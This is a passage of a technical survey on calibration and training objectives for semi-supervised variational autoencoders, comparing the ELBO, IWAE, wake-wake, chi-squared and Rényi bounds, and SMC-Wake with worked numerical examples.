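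The second class in the table has an exact probability of 0.3. When the classifier gives it 0.01, the slope is −0.038 under the reverse KL and −0.29 under the forward KL. When the classifier gives it 0.0001, the slopes are −0.0009 and −0.30. The reverse KL therefore does almost nothing to restore a class that the classifier has nearly ruled out, so a classifier that becomes overconfident early in training may stay that way for a long time.

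### Unequal gaps between classes

The reverse KL does favour the wrong class probabilities when the approximation of the other hidden variables is better for some classes than for others. Let v stand for all the hidden variables except the class, and define the gap for class c as

    KL_c = KL( q(v|x,c) || p(v|x,c) )

The reverse KL over the class and v together is then

    KL(q||p) = Σ_c q(c|x) [ log( q(c|x)/p(c|x) ) + KL_c ]
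             = Σ_c q(c|x) log( q(c|x) / ( p(c|x) exp(−KL_c) ) )

The second line is the divergence of the classifier from the distribution proportional to p(c|x) exp(−KL_c), plus a term that does not depend on the classifier. If the gaps are fixed, the best classifier is therefore

    q(c|x) ∝ p(c|x) exp(−KL_c)

The same formula follows from the unlabelled objective. The best classifier is proportional to exp(B(x,c)), where each bound B(x,c) equals log p(x,c) − KL_c, so it uses the bounds as though they were exact log-probabilities.

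If two classes are equally likely under the exact posterior but have gaps of 2 and 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), the classifier that minimises the reverse KL gives them 95% and 5%. Its reverse KL is 2.64 nats, against 3.5 for the correct 50/50 split, so a better optimiser would not restore that split. Gaps of this size can arise from ordinary correlations. A pair of variables with a correlation of 0.8 adds 0.51 nats to the gap of an independent approximation, so four such pairs in one class's style vector and ten in the other's would give gaps of 2.0 and 5.1 nats.

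Only the differences between gaps matter, and they can also make the classifier less confident. If the exact posterior is 95/5, and the gap is 5 for the likelier class and 2 for the other, the best classifier gives 49/51.

Such errors do not necessarily cancel over a data set. Suppose that every image has an exact posterior of 95/5, that the model is calibrated, and that a gap difference of 3 nats favours the likelier class in half of the images and the other class in the rest. In the first half the classifier is overconfident, because it reports 99.7% and is right 95% of the time. In the second half it reports 49/51 and loses accuracy, because it narrowly picks the less likely class.

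Felhi, Leroux and Seddah (2020), in *Controlling the Interaction Between Generation and Inference in Semi-Supervised Variational Autoencoders*, reached a compatible conclusion while studying why unlabelled data help. They noted that the unlabelled bound affects the encoder only through a joint divergence over the label and the other hidden variables. They replaced this bound with an objective that draws several values of the other variables and averages the importance weights for each class. As the number of draws grows, the gaps vanish and only KL(q(c|x)||p(c|x)) remains, which is lowest at the exact class posterior. They tested the objective on film reviews and news articles and reported better accuracy, but did not measure calibration.

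### When the classes share a code

Gaps also depend on how the encoder handles the class. In Kingma and colleagues' formulas, the mean of the style vector depends on the class but its spread does not, so a class whose style posterior has an unusual width will have a larger gap. Other versions of M2, including Felhi and colleagues' text classifier and the online tutorial *Semi-supervised Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, ignore the class when encoding the remaining variables. Their approximation is q(v|x) q(c|x), so each class's gap measures the mismatch between the same bell curve and that class's own posterior. Moving the curve towards one class's posterior increases the gaps for the others.

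This can make an unrestricted classifier overconfident even after perfect training. Suppose that two classes have equal posterior probability and that v is a single number, with posterior N(−m, 1) under one class and N(m, 1) under the other. If the encoder uses N(a, 1) for both, the gaps are (a+m)²/2 and (a−m)²/2. With the best classifier for each a, the reverse KL is

    −log( ½ exp(−(a+m)²/2) + ½ exp(−(a−m)²/2) )

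This is lowest where a mixture of the two bell curves is highest. If their centres are at most two standard deviations apart, the mixture has a single peak halfway between them, and the classifier correctly assigns 50% to each class. Beyond that distance, the mixture has two peaks and the best encoder moves to one of them. At three standard deviations, the classifier assigns 98.8% to one class and 1.2% to the other.

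In M1+M2 the classifier takes z as input, which avoids this problem. But q(z|x) is a single bell curve, and an ambiguous image may have a posterior over z with one peak for each plausible class. If the peaks are at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the best single bell curve under the reverse KL covers only the heavier peak. Even an exact q(c|z) then gives that peak's class a probability of more than 99% instead of 60%. The remark by Lopez and colleagues that the reverse KL can cover only one mode applies here to the code z, not the label. Their proposition excludes this case by assuming that the encoder is exact for z.

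Encoders can also share network layers. Felhi and colleagues pass each text through one recurrent network, then use three small output layers to compute the mean of v, its spread and the class scores. An update that improves the approximation of v therefore also changes the class scores, which could make the classifier more or less confident.

### The classification loss

The classification loss, −log q(c|x), can cause overconfidence even without the reverse KL. Averaged over unlimited data, it equals a forward KL from the labels to the classifier plus a constant, so it is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the true class frequencies. But each training image usually has only one label, so the loss on that image keeps falling as the classifier's probability for that label approaches 100%. A network that can memorise 100 labelled images can therefore minimise the loss by becoming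 certain about them, and it may carry that certainty over to similar images. Lopez and colleagues also expect the loss to worsen overconfidence, because neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated. For unlabelled images, the generative model can counteract this only through the reverse KL, whose slope shrinks as the classifier nears certainty.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss belongs in a probabilistic objective. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) calls it unjustified by either the generative model or the encoder. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, note that the objective bounds the likelihood of the observed data only if α is zero. Kingma and colleagues had already argued that the loss follows from treating the class frequencies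 as unknown, with a symmetric Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities). In the tutorial's version of this derivation, the approximate posterior over the frequencies has to depend on the image and ignore the observed label, a choice made so that labelled images train the classifier. The derivation gives no reason to expect calibrated probabilities.

A similar problem occurs outside generative models. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026), which is about outlining structures in 3D medical scans, describes methods that use a model's own predictions as labels when its confidence exceeds a threshold. If the model is confidently wrong, training on those predictions reinforces the errors, and the errors cannot be detected from the confidence scores. M2 weights every class by its current probability instead of using a threshold, but its decoder can reinforce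 errors in a related way.

### A decoder that adapts to the encoder

The calculations so far held the generative model fixed, but training changes it too. In the unlabelled objective, q(c|x) weights the bound for each class. If the classifier gives an ambiguous image a 99% probability of being a 4 and a 1% probability of being a 9, the decoder learns almost entirely to generate that image as a 4. This moves the model's own posterior towards the classifier's prediction. Once the model itself is overconfident, neither a better encoder nor importance weighting can correct it.

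Training also directly pushes the decoder towards a simpler posterior. In the example with centres three standard deviations apart, even the best encoder has a reverse KL of 0.68, which lowers the ELBO for every such image. The decoder can avoid this penalty by attributing the image to only one class, which makes the model overconfident. It can also generate the image from the same code under both classes. The posterior over the code then has a single peak that one bell curve can fit, but the label no longer affects the image.

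Yacoby and colleagues demonstrated the latter outcome and named it functional collapse. Their test data lie close to a semicircle. A hidden number z and a label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, together set the position along the arc. If F(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the position as a fraction of the arc is √F(z) for label 0 and F(z)³ for label 1. The top of the arc corresponds to z = −0.67 under label 0 and z = 0.82 under label 1. Because the noise is small, the distribution of z given a point there has two narrow, well-separated peaks.

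The VAE learned the overall distribution of points well, but it collapsed the two labels onto nearly the same curve. Yacoby and colleagues trained the model ten times, starting half the runs at the true parameters, and kept the run with the best objective value. The model from that run had collapsed, so the cause was the objective rather than a failed search. The model also collapsed when trained with lagging inference networks, a method designed to escape poor local optima.

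Functional collapse makes the model underconfident about the label. Ignoring the noise, the true probability of label 0 is about 65% at the top of the arc and 11% a tenth of the way along it. A fully collapsed model gives 50% everywhere. A classifier trained on the labels could still be roughly right, and importance weights from the collapsed model would then make the classifier's probabilities worse by pulling them towards 50%. One therefore needs some evidence that the model has learned what distinguishes the classes before using its posterior to correct a classifier.

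An importance-weighted objective kept the two curves apart in this experiment but fit the overall distribution worse, scoring 0.69 against the VAE's 0.20 on a nearest-neighbour test where lower is better. Yacoby and colleagues report a similar trade-off on three real data sets with 10% of the labels, but their measurements show it clearly only for the Titanic passengers. On data about diabetic eye disease, the importance-weighted model was better on average both overall and within each class. On a survey of contraceptive use, it was better overall but worse within every class.

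The classification loss does not prevent collapse either. In a version of the semicircle with a continuous label, increasing α made the predictions more accurate but brought the distributions for different labels closer together. *Semi-unsupervised Learning of Human Activity using Deep Generative Models* (2018) reports that M2 can fail to learn an informative classifier when trained without any labels.

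## How the alternative objectives work

The ELBO and its proposed alternatives are all computed from importance weights. For each image, these methods draw codes z from the encoder and compute the weights w = p(x,z)/q(z|x). The ELBO is the average of log w, while the alternatives average other functions of w, such as its square. The VAE and the importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE) train the encoder and decoder on the same objective. Wake-wake and the χ-VAE train the decoder on the IWAE's bound but train the encoder to minimize a separate divergence.

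### The importance-weighted bound

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, objected that the ELBO heavily penalises draws that explain the image badly, even when many other draws explain it well. They argued that an encoder with only 20% of its draws in the right region may be good enough for accurate inference. They wanted to train a better generative model, whose posteriors need not fit the encoder's simple shape, rather than to improve calibration.

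Their bound uses K draws and averages the weights inside the logarithm:

    L_K = E[ log( (w₁ + … + w_K) / K ) ]  ≤  log p(x)

The expected value of a weight under q is p(x), so the mean of K weights is an unbiased estimate of p(x). Because the logarithm is concave, the expected log of this mean is a lower bound on log p(x). With K = 1, the bound is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that the bound never falls as K increases, and that it approaches log p(x) if the weights have an upper limit.

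In a training step, the program multiplies random noise by the encoder's standard deviation and adds the mean to obtain each draw. This "reparameterisation" makes the draw a smooth function of the encoder's output, so gradients can pass through it. The program then divides each weight by the sum of all K weights, which gives the normalised weight w̃ₖ, and moves both networks in the direction

    Σₖ w̃ₖ ∇ log wₖ

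The amount of computation grows in proportion to K. For large K, Burda and colleagues cut it by a factor of about three by picking one draw at random, with probability w̃ₖ, and computing the gradient for that draw alone, which makes the update noisier.

The decoder's update direction is Σₖ w̃ₖ ∇ log p(x,zₖ), which estimates the gradient of log p(x) itself. In the untidy-digit example, the exact posterior is 60% for the 4 and 40% for the 9, but the encoder gives the 9 only 1%. The 9's expected share of the weight in the decoder's update is 1% under the ELBO, but 8% under the importance-weighted bound with 10 draws and 31% with 100. More draws therefore weaken the feedback through which an overconfident encoder makes the decoder overconfident too.

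### The gap and the chi-squared divergence

The distance between the bound and log p(x) has a simple approximation when K is large. Let rₖ = wₖ/p(x), which equals p(zₖ|x)/q(zₖ|x). Under q, this ratio has mean 1 and variance E_q[(p/q)²] − 1, which is χ²(p||q). The mean r̄ of K independent ratios has variance χ²(p||q)/K. Since log(1 + y) is close to y − y²/2 for small y,

    log p(x) − L_K = −E[ log r̄ ] ≈ ½ Var(r̄) = χ²(p||q) / (2K)

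*Forward χ² Divergence Based Variational Importance Sampling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (Domke and Sheldon, 2018) proves the limit under two conditions. The weights must have a finite moment of some order above 2, which rules out an encoder that is much too narrow. The average of 1/r̄ must also stay finite as K grows, which rules out an encoder that produces near-zero weights too often.

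For the untidy digit, χ²(p||q) is 15.4, and the approximation becomes accurate only once K is well above that:

| Draws K | Actual gap | χ²/(2K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 |

The IWAE's encoder minimises the reverse KL when trained with one draw, and approximately minimises the chi-squared divergence when trained with very many. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.8, going from one draw to very many would raise the fitted variance of an independent q from 0.36 to about 1.37, so q would change from overconfident to slightly underconfident about each variable.

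In *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc and colleagues (2025) extended this observation about the bound to the networks' parameters. They proved that as the number of images n and the number of draws K both go to infinity, the decoder's parameters converge to those of maximum likelihood, and the encoder's to those that minimize the chi-squared divergence averaged over the data. For the decoder to become as precise as exact maximum likelihood, K has to grow faster than a power of n whose exponent is between ½ and 1 and depends on the moments of the weights. The encoder result assumes finite fourth moments of the weights, a unique best encoder and a continuous variance. The researchers acknowledge that complex, non-smooth deep generative models do not satisfy all these conditions. The theorem describes the best parameters, which noisy training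 may not reach.

*Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Huang, Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that a higher bound does not in general imply lower variance in the weights, or vice versa. The bound and the variance converge together only if the weights and their logarithms cannot take extreme values.

### Raw draws and reweighted draws

The importance-weighted bound scores the encoder together with a correction step. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017), in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders*, describe the distribution that results:

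1. Draw K codes from q(z|x).
2. Compute their normalised weights.
3. Pick one of the K codes at random, with those weights as probabilities.

The distribution of the picked code equals q when K = 1 and approaches the posterior as K grows. In the digit example, the raw encoder gives the 9 a probability of 1%, but the picked code is a 9 in 8% of cases with K = 10, 31% with K = 100 and about 39% with K = 1,000.

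Domke and Sheldon showed that the gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood is the sum of two divergences. The first is the reverse KL from the distribution of the picked code to the posterior, which is the error that matters for decisions. The second concerns the K − 1 codes that were not picked and does not affect the quality of the approximation. With K = 100 in the digit example, the first is 0.018 nats and the second is 0.053. Maximising the bound therefore minimises an upper limit on the error of the reweighted draws.

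The raw encoder's error can be much larger. Suppose the encoder gives the 9 a probability of 10% instead of 40%. The ELBO is 0.23 nats below log p(x), but the importance-weighted bound with 100 draws is only 0.005 below, because importance weighting already raises the 9's probability to 39%. Improving the encoder would therefore raise the bound very little, and a plug-in estimate from the current encoder would still give the 9 a probability of 10%.

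The raw encoder errs in another way when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. For the earlier peaks at −3 and 3, the chi-squared optimum is a wide curve that often draws codes from the gap between them. Reweighting discards most of those draws, but the plug-in estimate keeps them. Cremer and colleagues saw a similar effect in an IWAE trained on handwritten digits with K = 50 and two latent variables. Codes drawn directly from the encoder produced some anomalous reconstructions, while codes picked by reweighting produced much more accurate ones.

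*Advances in Black-Box VI* (2020) distinguishes importance-weighted training from importance-weighted sampling. Sampling can improve the estimates from any trained encoder, including one trained with the ELBO. Training on the importance-weighted bound makes sense if the encoder's draws will later be reweighted, but it does not guarantee a good plug-in estimate.

### Wake-wake and the forward KL

Wake-wake trains the decoder exactly as the IWAE does, with the gradient Σₖ w̃ₖ ∇ log p(x,zₖ). *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) points out that the two decoder updates are identical. The encoder's update is different, because it minimises an estimate of the forward KL. Only the term with log q depends on the encoder, so

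    −∇ KL(p||q) = E_p[ ∇ log q(z|x) ]
                = E_q[ w ∇ log q(z|x) ] / p(x)
                ≈ Σₖ w̃ₖ ∇ log q(zₖ|x)

The second line replaces an average over the unknown posterior with a weighted average over q. The third line replaces the unknown p(x) with the mean of the same K weights. The update raises the encoder's log-probability at each draw in proportion to that draw's normalised weight. The encoder and decoder updates use the same draws and weights, as described in *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019).

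Bornschein and Bengio introduced this update in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014). The algorithm learns from real data in its wake phase. In its sleep phase, the model generates its own data, and the encoder learns to recover the z behind each example. The sleep update needs no importance weights because the correct z is known. However, as *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (2018) stresses, the sleep update averages over images from the current model, which may differ greatly from real ones. Wake-wake drops the sleep phase and uses the wake update for both networks.

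The wake update treats the draws as fixed numbers and needs no gradient through them, so it works unchanged for discrete hidden variables such as class labels, for which reparameterisation is not directly available. However, the update is biased at finite K. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) states that the estimate converges to the forward-KL gradient as K goes to infinity, under mild conditions. With one draw, the normalised weight is always 1, so the average update is zero. With K draws, the update moves the encoder towards the distribution of the picked code instead of the exact posterior. This distribution gets closer to the posterior as the encoder improves, so in the digit example the bias slows the correction but does not stop it.

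Unlike the IWAE, wake-wake has no single objective that both networks optimize. A decoder update can raise the decoder's bound while moving the true posterior further from the encoder's distribution, and the encoder then has to adjust to the new posterior.

### The chi-squared upper bound and the χ-VAE

Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, found a way to minimise the chi-squared divergence without knowing the posterior. Since w = p(x) × p(z|x)/q(z|x), the average squared weight is

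    E_q[w²] = p(x)² E_q[ (p(z|x)/q(z|x))² ] = p(x)² ( 1 + χ²(p||q) )

Half the logarithm of both sides gives the χ upper bound, or CUBO:

    CUBO = ½ log E_q[w²] = log p(x) + ½ log( 1 + χ²(p||q) )

One expression in the paper's derivation omits the factor p(x)², but the final formula is right. The second term is never negative, so the CUBO is at least log p(x). With the decoder fixed, lowering the CUBO lowers the chi-squared divergence. The ELBO and the CUBO bound log p(x) from below and above. For the untidy digit, the ELBO is −5.06, log p(x) is −4.61 and the CUBO is −3.21.

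One way to estimate the CUBO is to average w² over some draws and take the logarithm. This estimate is too low on average, by the same argument that makes L_K a lower bound, and it may fall below log p(x). Dieng and colleagues therefore minimise E_q[w²], which has the same minimiser and can be estimated without bias. Gradient descent on E_q[w²] follows the direction E_q[ w² ∇ log q(z|x) ]. In the digit example, a draw of the 9 counts 66 times as much as a draw of the 4 in the wake update, and about 4,400 times as much in the chi-squared update.

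Minimising E_q[w²] is equivalent to minimising the chi-squared divergence only for one image at a time. A VAE's encoder serves all images, and summing E_q[w²] over them multiplies each image's divergence by p(x)². If log p(x) is 5 nats higher for one image than for another, the first counts about 22,000 times as much. An encoder with limited capacity would then fit the images to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Li and colleagues instead minimise the logarithm of E_q[w²], which turns the factor p(x)² into an added constant that doesn't affect the encoder. The resulting gradient estimate divides each squared weight by the sum of the squared weights, so it is biased in the same way as the wake update.

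The χ-VAE of Lopez and colleagues alternates between updating the decoder along the gradient of the importance-weighted bound and updating the encoder to reduce E_q[w²], holding the other network fixed each time. They present it as an incremental variant of wake-wake that combines existing parts.

One of those parts is an encoder with heavy tails. When p and q are both normal with the same mean and one variable, χ²(p||q) is infinite unless the variance of q is more than half that of p. If the posterior has standard deviation 1 and the encoder 0.6, the encoder's variance is 0.36 and the objective is infinite. A Student's t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its density falls off as a power of the distance from the centre, far more slowly than a normal density. With five degrees of freedom and the same scale, it gives a divergence of 0.27. The program samples from it by drawing a normal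 vector, dividing it by a random scale and adding the mean, so reparameterisation still works. The t distribution keeps the divergence finite for a normal posterior, though not for every posterior, and it still has only one peak.

Heavy tails suit importance weighting more generally. Domke and Sheldon explain that with one draw the main danger is a very small weight, whose logarithm is hugely negative, so the ELBO favours light tails. With many draws the main danger is a very large weight, which arises where q is far below p. In their one-dimensional example with a posterior of several peaks, an approximation centred near one peak was better with one draw, while a heavy-tailed one in the middle was better with many.

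Dieng and colleagues note that when a posterior has several peaks and the approximation has only one, concentrating on a single peak may give better predictions than spreading over all of them.

### The Rényi family and the VR-IWAE bound

The ELBO and the CUBO belong to one family, the variational Rényi (VR) bounds of Li and Turner. In the notation of Daudel, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders*, the bound is

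    VR_α = 1/(1 − α) × log E_q[ w^(1−α) ]

It tends to the ELBO as α approaches 1, equals log p(x) at α = 0, and is the CUBO at α = −1. Positive values of α give lower bounds and negative values give upper bounds. This α runs in the opposite direction from the order in the Rényi formula given earlier, which follows Margossian and colleagues and matches the order n that Dieng and colleagues use for their upper bounds. The two numbers always sum to 1:

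| Divergence | α in the VR bound | Order in the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | −1 | 2 |

At α = 0, the Rényi bound equals log p(x) for any encoder, so it cannot train the encoder. When α is slightly above 0, the bound is lower than log p(x) by approximately α × KL(p||q). Maximising the bound over encoders then nearly minimises the forward KL, but the encoder's gradient shrinks as α approaches 0.

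A program can estimate a VR bound by averaging w^(1−α) over K draws, but the logarithm again makes the estimate biased. Daudel and colleagues treat the average value of this estimate as an objective in its own right, the VR-IWAE bound:

    L_K,α = 1/(1 − α) × E[ log( (w₁^(1−α) + … + w_K^(1−α)) / K ) ]

For α between 0 and 1, this is a lower bound on log p(x), and its gradient has an unbiased estimate. It equals the IWAE bound at α = 0 and tends to the ELBO as α approaches 1. Researchers already used the same training algorithm for the VR bound, so the new bound justified existing practice.

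The gap again has an approximation for large K:

    log p(x) − L_K,α ≈ [ log p(x) − VR_α ] + γ²_α / (2K)

Here γ²_α is the variance of w^(1−α), after rescaling to mean 1, divided by 1 − α. Only the second term shrinks with more draws, and a larger α usually makes it smaller. In one example from Daudel and colleagues, p and q are normal distributions of the same shape whose centres differ by 1 in every coordinate. With 10 coordinates, the ELBO is 5 nats below log p(x). At α = ½ the gap is about 2.5 + 11/K. At α = 0 the formula gives 11,000/K, which exceeds the ELBO's gap until K is above 2,200, so the formula is unreliable for smaller K. The number of draws needed to make it reliable grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables.

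The formula also implies that what the encoder learns jumps at α = 0 when K is large. For any fixed α above 0, the first term dominates, and the encoder minimises a divergence between the reverse and the forward KL. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the fitted variance is 0.6 at α = ½ and close to 1 for a small positive α. At α = 0 the first term vanishes, so the second term determines what the encoder learns, and the variance is 1.37. Tuning α between 0 and 1 therefore sets a compromise between the two KL divergences, and only the IWAE (α = 0) has the chi-squared limit.

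*Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (Jiang, Matsubara and Tran, 2026) keeps these objectives but changes how they are optimised. Ordinary gradient descent treats the mean and covariance of q as a list of numbers, while the new method measures a step by how far it moves the probability mass of the normal distribution. Jiang, Matsubara and Tran prove that the signal-to-noise ratio of their gradient does not vanish as K grows, whereas that of the ordinary gradient of the importance-weighted bound falls in proportion to 1/√K. The same holds for the VR-IWAE bound. They derive the method for a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and covariance, so using it in a VAE would require a further step to train the encoder network.

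### Choosing a model, then combining encoders

An encoder that is good for training the decoder may not be good for making decisions. Lopez and colleagues show why using the reverse KL divergence between normal distributions, which contains the encoder's variance divided by the posterior's variance. A wider encoder therefore makes the bound penalise decoders with narrow posteriors more heavily, which further distorts the choice of decoder. But importance sampling benefits from an encoder that is somewhat too wide, so they use a three-step procedure that separates training the decoder from making decisions.

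1. Train several complete models, for example as a VAE, an IWAE, a wake-wake model and a χ-VAE. Keep the one with the highest importance-weighted bound on held-out data, computed with many draws.
2. Freeze the decoder of that model and fit several new encoders to it, each with a different objective.
3. Use all the new encoders together as proposals for importance sampling, and base decisions on the reweighted draws.

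The first step compares models by a bound that also depends on their encoders. With a finite number of draws, a good model with a poor encoder can score below a worse model with a good encoder. The large number of draws (10,000 in most of their experiments) reduces this risk.

The third step is called multiple importance sampling. In their tests on a linear model, Lopez and colleagues combined the IWAE, wake-wake and χ-VAE encoders with the prior, in equal parts:

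    q_mix = ¼ ( q_IWAE + q_WW + q_χ + prior )
    w = p(x,z) / q_mix

Huang and colleagues explain that no single proposal in such a mixture has to match the whole posterior, as long as the proposals match it together. Encoders with one peak each can therefore represent a posterior with several peaks if they settle on different peaks.

A bad proposal does limited harm because the mixture's density is everywhere at least a quarter of each component's density, so its average squared weight is at most four times that of the best component. The gain from mixing can be much larger. If one encoder gives the 9 a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%, an equal mixture of the two gives it 25.5%. The mixture's chi-squared divergence from the 60/40 posterior is 0.11, compared with 15.4 for the first encoder alone.

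The prior acts as a safeguard because it gives some probability to every value of z that the model allows. For black-and-white pixels, p(x|z) is at most 1, and a quarter of the draws come from the prior, so no weight can exceed 4 and the variance is always finite. But the variance may still be far too large relative to p(x) to be useful, since p(x) can be smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for an image of several hundred pixels. If all the encoders miss a region, few of the prior's draws may land in the part of it where the posterior is high.

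The procedure takes several times as long as training one VAE. In the experiment with the linear model, a single VAE took 12 seconds to train and the first two steps took 53 seconds. The third step requires no further training.

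## Why mode-covering objectives are hard to train

Most of the forward-KL and chi-squared fits described so far are ideal solutions, calculated exactly. Training may not reach them because it uses gradients estimated from a limited number of draws. In several of the experiments below, a method that targeted a mode-covering divergence produced an approximation about as narrow as the reverse KL's, or narrower.

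### Encoders that learn from their own draws

The wake update uses draws from the encoder, so a peak that the encoder misses contributes almost nothing. For example, suppose the encoder has settled on N(3, 1) for the posterior with equal peaks at −3 and 3. About one draw in 3.5 million lands below −2, where most of the left-hand peak lies. With 100 draws per update, 87% of updates contain no draw below zero. In those updates the ratio p/q is close to 0.5 for nearly every draw, so the weights are almost equal and the average update is close to zero. Yet the forward KL is 8.3, compared with 0.46 for the best normal distribution.

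McNamara, Loper and Regier, in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024), call this a circular pathology. They study a surrogate objective:

    L(q) = −E[ Σₖ w̃ₖ log q(zₖ|x) ],   with z₁, …, z_K drawn from q

The gradient of L is the wake update if one treats the draws and their weights as constants. For any K, some q other than the posterior has a lower L than the posterior. The proof takes q to be uniform between 0 and a small number δ. Every draw then has density 1/δ, and the normalised weights sum to 1, so L equals log δ whatever the weights are. L therefore falls without limit as δ shrinks.

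Their numerical example has a single hidden variable with prior N(0, 10²) and an observation x with distribution N(z, 1), which makes the posterior a normal distribution with variance 0.99. They estimated the surrogate objective with 10,000 draws:

| Distribution that produces the draws | Surrogate objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.4 |
| N(0, 0.0001²) | −4.7 |
| N(0, 0.00001²) | −6.8 |
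| N(0, 0.000001²) | −9.4 |
| N(0, 0.0000001²) | −11.8 |

The widest of the four needles has a true forward KL of at least 49 million nats.

This does not prove that wake-wake training ends at a needle, and McNamara and colleagues present the link as a conjecture. The real update ignores how changing q would change the draws, so it does not minimise L. In this example, the average update widens the needle. The posterior is almost flat over such a narrow range, so the weights are roughly proportional to 1/q and the outermost draws get the largest weights. Collapse is easier to explain when a single draw has nearly all the weight. The update then fits q to that one point, and a bell curve's density there keeps rising as it centres on the point and narrows.

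Their experiments did show collapse on the "two moons" problem, a standard test for inference methods in which the posterior over two hidden variables consists of two separate crescents facing each other. The encoder was a normalising flow flexible enough to represent both crescents. With 1,000 draws per update, wake training concentrated the probability at almost a single point within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps. A defensive version, which took half of its draws from the prior, did better but still matched the crescents poorly. The crescents fill less than 1% of the square that the prior covers, so only a handful of the prior's draws can land in them. The comparison rests on plots of the posteriors for a few observations, not on a numerical score.

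The second experiment also trained a decoder, on 1,000 labelled MNIST digits. Wake training gave all images of the same digit nearly the same code, and the reconstructions of different zeros looked almost identical. The model assumed pixel noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes the importance weights extremely uneven. If one code reproduces all 784 pixels with an error of 0.100 and another with an error of 0.101, the likelihood of the first is more than 10³⁰⁰ times higher. A model with more pixel noise would have more even weights, so this experiment is a harsh test.

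### Replacing the draws with sequential Monte Carlo

The remedy proposed by McNamara and colleagues, called SMC-Wake, keeps the wake update but takes the draws from a sampler that does not use the encoder. The sampler works in stages:

1. Draw K codes from the prior.
2. Weight each code by p(x|z) raised to a small power, and resample the codes in proportion to their weights.
3. Move each code by a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo, so that copies of the same code spread out.
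4. Raise the power and repeat until the target is the full posterior.

The gradual increase resembles the annealing described earlier, except that it flattens the likelihood but not the prior. A single run still gives a biased gradient. SMC-Wake reduces the bias by combining many runs for the same image, each weighted by its estimate of p(x). With K fixed, the bias tends to zero as the number of runs grows.

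SMC-Wake recovered the shape of the crescents, and its digit reconstructions closely matched the originals. The third test was to infer 11 physical parameters of galaxies from simulated spectra. SMC-Wake's posteriors generally matched those from long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs but were somewhat too wide, as one would expect from the forward KL. Wake training was numerically unstable on this problem.

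The remedy takes considerably more computation. Every stage evaluates the model for all K codes at each Markov chain step (5 steps in the two-moons test and 50 in the galaxy test), whereas a wake update evaluates each code once. The sampler also has to run separately for every image, which loses part of the speed an encoder is meant to provide. The researchers saved time by rerunning the sampler for one observation every 10 or 50 steps and otherwise reusing old draws. The most thorough version would store 9.6 billion numbers for 60,000 images, with 100 runs of 100 draws per image and a code of 16 numbers. Keeping only the latest run avoids this but makes the gradients noisier. If the decoder is training at the same time, the stored draws also become outdated, and the guarantee holds only if the decoder eventually stops changing.

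In a test with 50 hidden variables, the posterior was normal and the encoder could represent it almost exactly, so the best achievable forward KL was close to zero. A related method, which uses the same sampler inside a Markov chain, still averaged 1,387 nats, and an older method whose proposals come from the encoder averaged 2,339. In a second test with 50 variables, one run with 10,000 codes ended with almost all the weight on a single code. Using 100 runs of 100 codes instead, the same total, gave a better encoder.

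### The encoder's fading gradient in the IWAE

The importance-weighted autoencoder has a different problem. Its bound approaches log p(x) as K grows, whatever the encoder, so the encoder has less and less effect on the bound and its gradient shrinks towards zero. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, proved that the gradient shrinks faster than its noise:

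    average encoder gradient ≈ −∇ χ²(p||q) / (2K)
    standard deviation of the estimate ∝ 1/√K

In the importance-weighted objective, the encoder's average gradient shrinks as 1/K, where K is the number of samples in the bound, because the gap between the bound and log p(x) shrinks at that rate. The gradient's standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√K, so its signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by the standard deviation, also falls as 1/√K. Averaging M separate estimates multiplies the ratio by √M, so keeping it constant as K rises from 1 to 100 takes M = 100, or 10,000 draws per image. The decoder's signal-to-noise ratio instead grows as √K, because its gradient tends to that of log p(x).

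The average gradient points in a better direction in the same limit in which noise overwhelms it. The convergence theorem of Cherief-Abdellatif and colleagues does not address this difficulty.

Rainforth and colleagues checked the result on a model with 20 hidden variables by estimating the gradient 10,000 times near the optimum. The signal-to-noise ratio of the encoder's gradient estimates followed the predicted rate from K = 1 upwards, and at large K an estimate was about equally likely to be positive or negative. They also measured how closely the estimates matched the direction of the average gradient for K = 1,000, and even by this measure, increasing K made the encoder's updates worse.

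Their simplest remedies divide a fixed number of draws into groups. MIWAE averages several importance-weighted bounds, one for each group, and uses the result for both networks. PIWAE uses the groups for the encoder only and trains the decoder on all the draws together. On MNIST, with 64 draws per image, the average test results over four runs were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | Groups for the encoder | Groups for the decoder | 64-draw bound | Estimated log p(x) |
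|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 64 of 1 | 64 of 1 | −86.69 | −86.21 |
| IWAE | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 | −86.11 | −84.52 |
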